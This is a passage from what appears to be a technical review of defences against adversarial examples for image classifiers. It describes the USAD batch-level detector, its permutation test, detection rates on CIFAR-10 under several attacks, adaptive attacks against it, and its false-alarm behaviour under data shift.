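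The guarantee limits how often an attacker can push the correct label out of the set. It therefore also limits wrong labels with low uncertainty, since a set whose only label is wrong can occur in at most a share a of all cases. An attacker can still make the sets larger, so an operator who abstains unless the set has one label may abstain on many images that the classifier gets right. The guarantee doesn't cover foreign inputs, because they have no correct label.

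### Testing batches instead of single inputs

Tramèr's theorem concerns detectors that judge one input at a time. An operator who sees many queries can also check whether a whole batch looks unusual. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of queries with a reference set of clean images, using two measurements of the features in the classifier's second-to-last layer.

USAD measures two properties of the features of a set of images. One is how spread out the features are, computed as 1 minus the average similarity between two images in the set. The other is how the features respond to noise. USAD adds slight random noise to each image 200 times and records how its features vary together. If attacked images are close to a decision boundary or depend on fragile patterns, they should respond differently from clean ones.

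USAD combines the two differences between the batch and the reference set into one number. To decide whether this number is unusually large, it runs a permutation test:

1. Mix the batch and the reference images together.
2. Split them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and compute the number again.
3. Repeat this 100 times, and raise an alarm if the original number is larger than about 95% of the results.

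If the batch is clean, the original split is just one more random split, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%. The table shows how often USAD raised an alarm for batches of 50 adversarial examples that had fooled a CIFAR-10 network:

| Attack | ε = 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 29.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Basic iterative method | 21.9% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
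| CW | 52.8% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FGSM | 81.0% | 84.2% | 85.8% | 98.7% | 100% |
| PGD | 66.3% | 92.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These are much better rates than an earlier batch test, SAMMD, achieved. But every image in these batches was adversarial, and an attacker can hide a few adversarial images among ordinary queries. For PGD at 8/255, where a fully adversarial batch is easy to detect, Zhou and colleagues varied the share of adversarial images:

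| Share of adversarial images | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% |

When 2% of the images were adversarial, USAD raised an alarm hardly more often than it would for clean images. The signal shrinks in proportion to the share of adversarial images, so detecting half that share requires about four times as much data. Larger batches alone aren't enough, because the precision of the test depends on nm/(n + m), where n is the number of reference images and m is the batch size. With 100 reference images, increasing the batch from 50 to 1,000 raises this value from 33 to only 91.

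In one adaptive attack on USAD, Zhou and colleagues used PGD at 4/255 to raise the loss and lower USAD's statistic at the same time. USAD still detected 81.8% of batches of 10 and all batches of 30 or more. Its measurement of spread was much weaker alone, with detection of batches of 10 falling from 100% to 18.6% when the attack targeted it. This PGD attack was fairly mild because it used only five steps and fixed weights for its two goals. An attacker would normally take more steps and try several weights.

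The other adaptive attack, a version of CW with 200 steps per image, lowered USAD's detection rate to 44.8% for batches of 50 adversarial images. A recent detector that judges single images caught none of the same examples. The average ℓ2 change was only 0.072. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is a third of the ℓ2 size of changing every value by 1/255, so the small perturbations may explain some of the batches USAD missed. Mixing clean images into the batches would presumably have lowered the detection rate further.

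Ordinary changes in the data can also cause alarms. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar photographs, the two measurements, each used alone, raised false alarms for 7.8% and 9.8% of clean batches instead of the intended 5%. When Zhou and colleagues raised the thresholds so that only 1% of these batches caused an alarm, each measurement still detected over 99% of PGD batches at 4/255. The full test takes 0.13 seconds per batch on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 seconds on ImageNet.

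USAD addresses wrong labels with low uncertainty only indirectly. The operator learns from an alarm that the batch contains something unusual, but not which answers to distrust, and the classifier's uncertainty estimates don't change. Zhou and colleagues tested only adversarial examples that had changed the label, so their results don't show whether USAD detects perturbations that make the classifier uncertain about correct labels. USAD responds to any large enough change in the features, so a batch with many foreign images might well trigger an alarm, but an attacker who makes such images look familiar is trying to remove that change.
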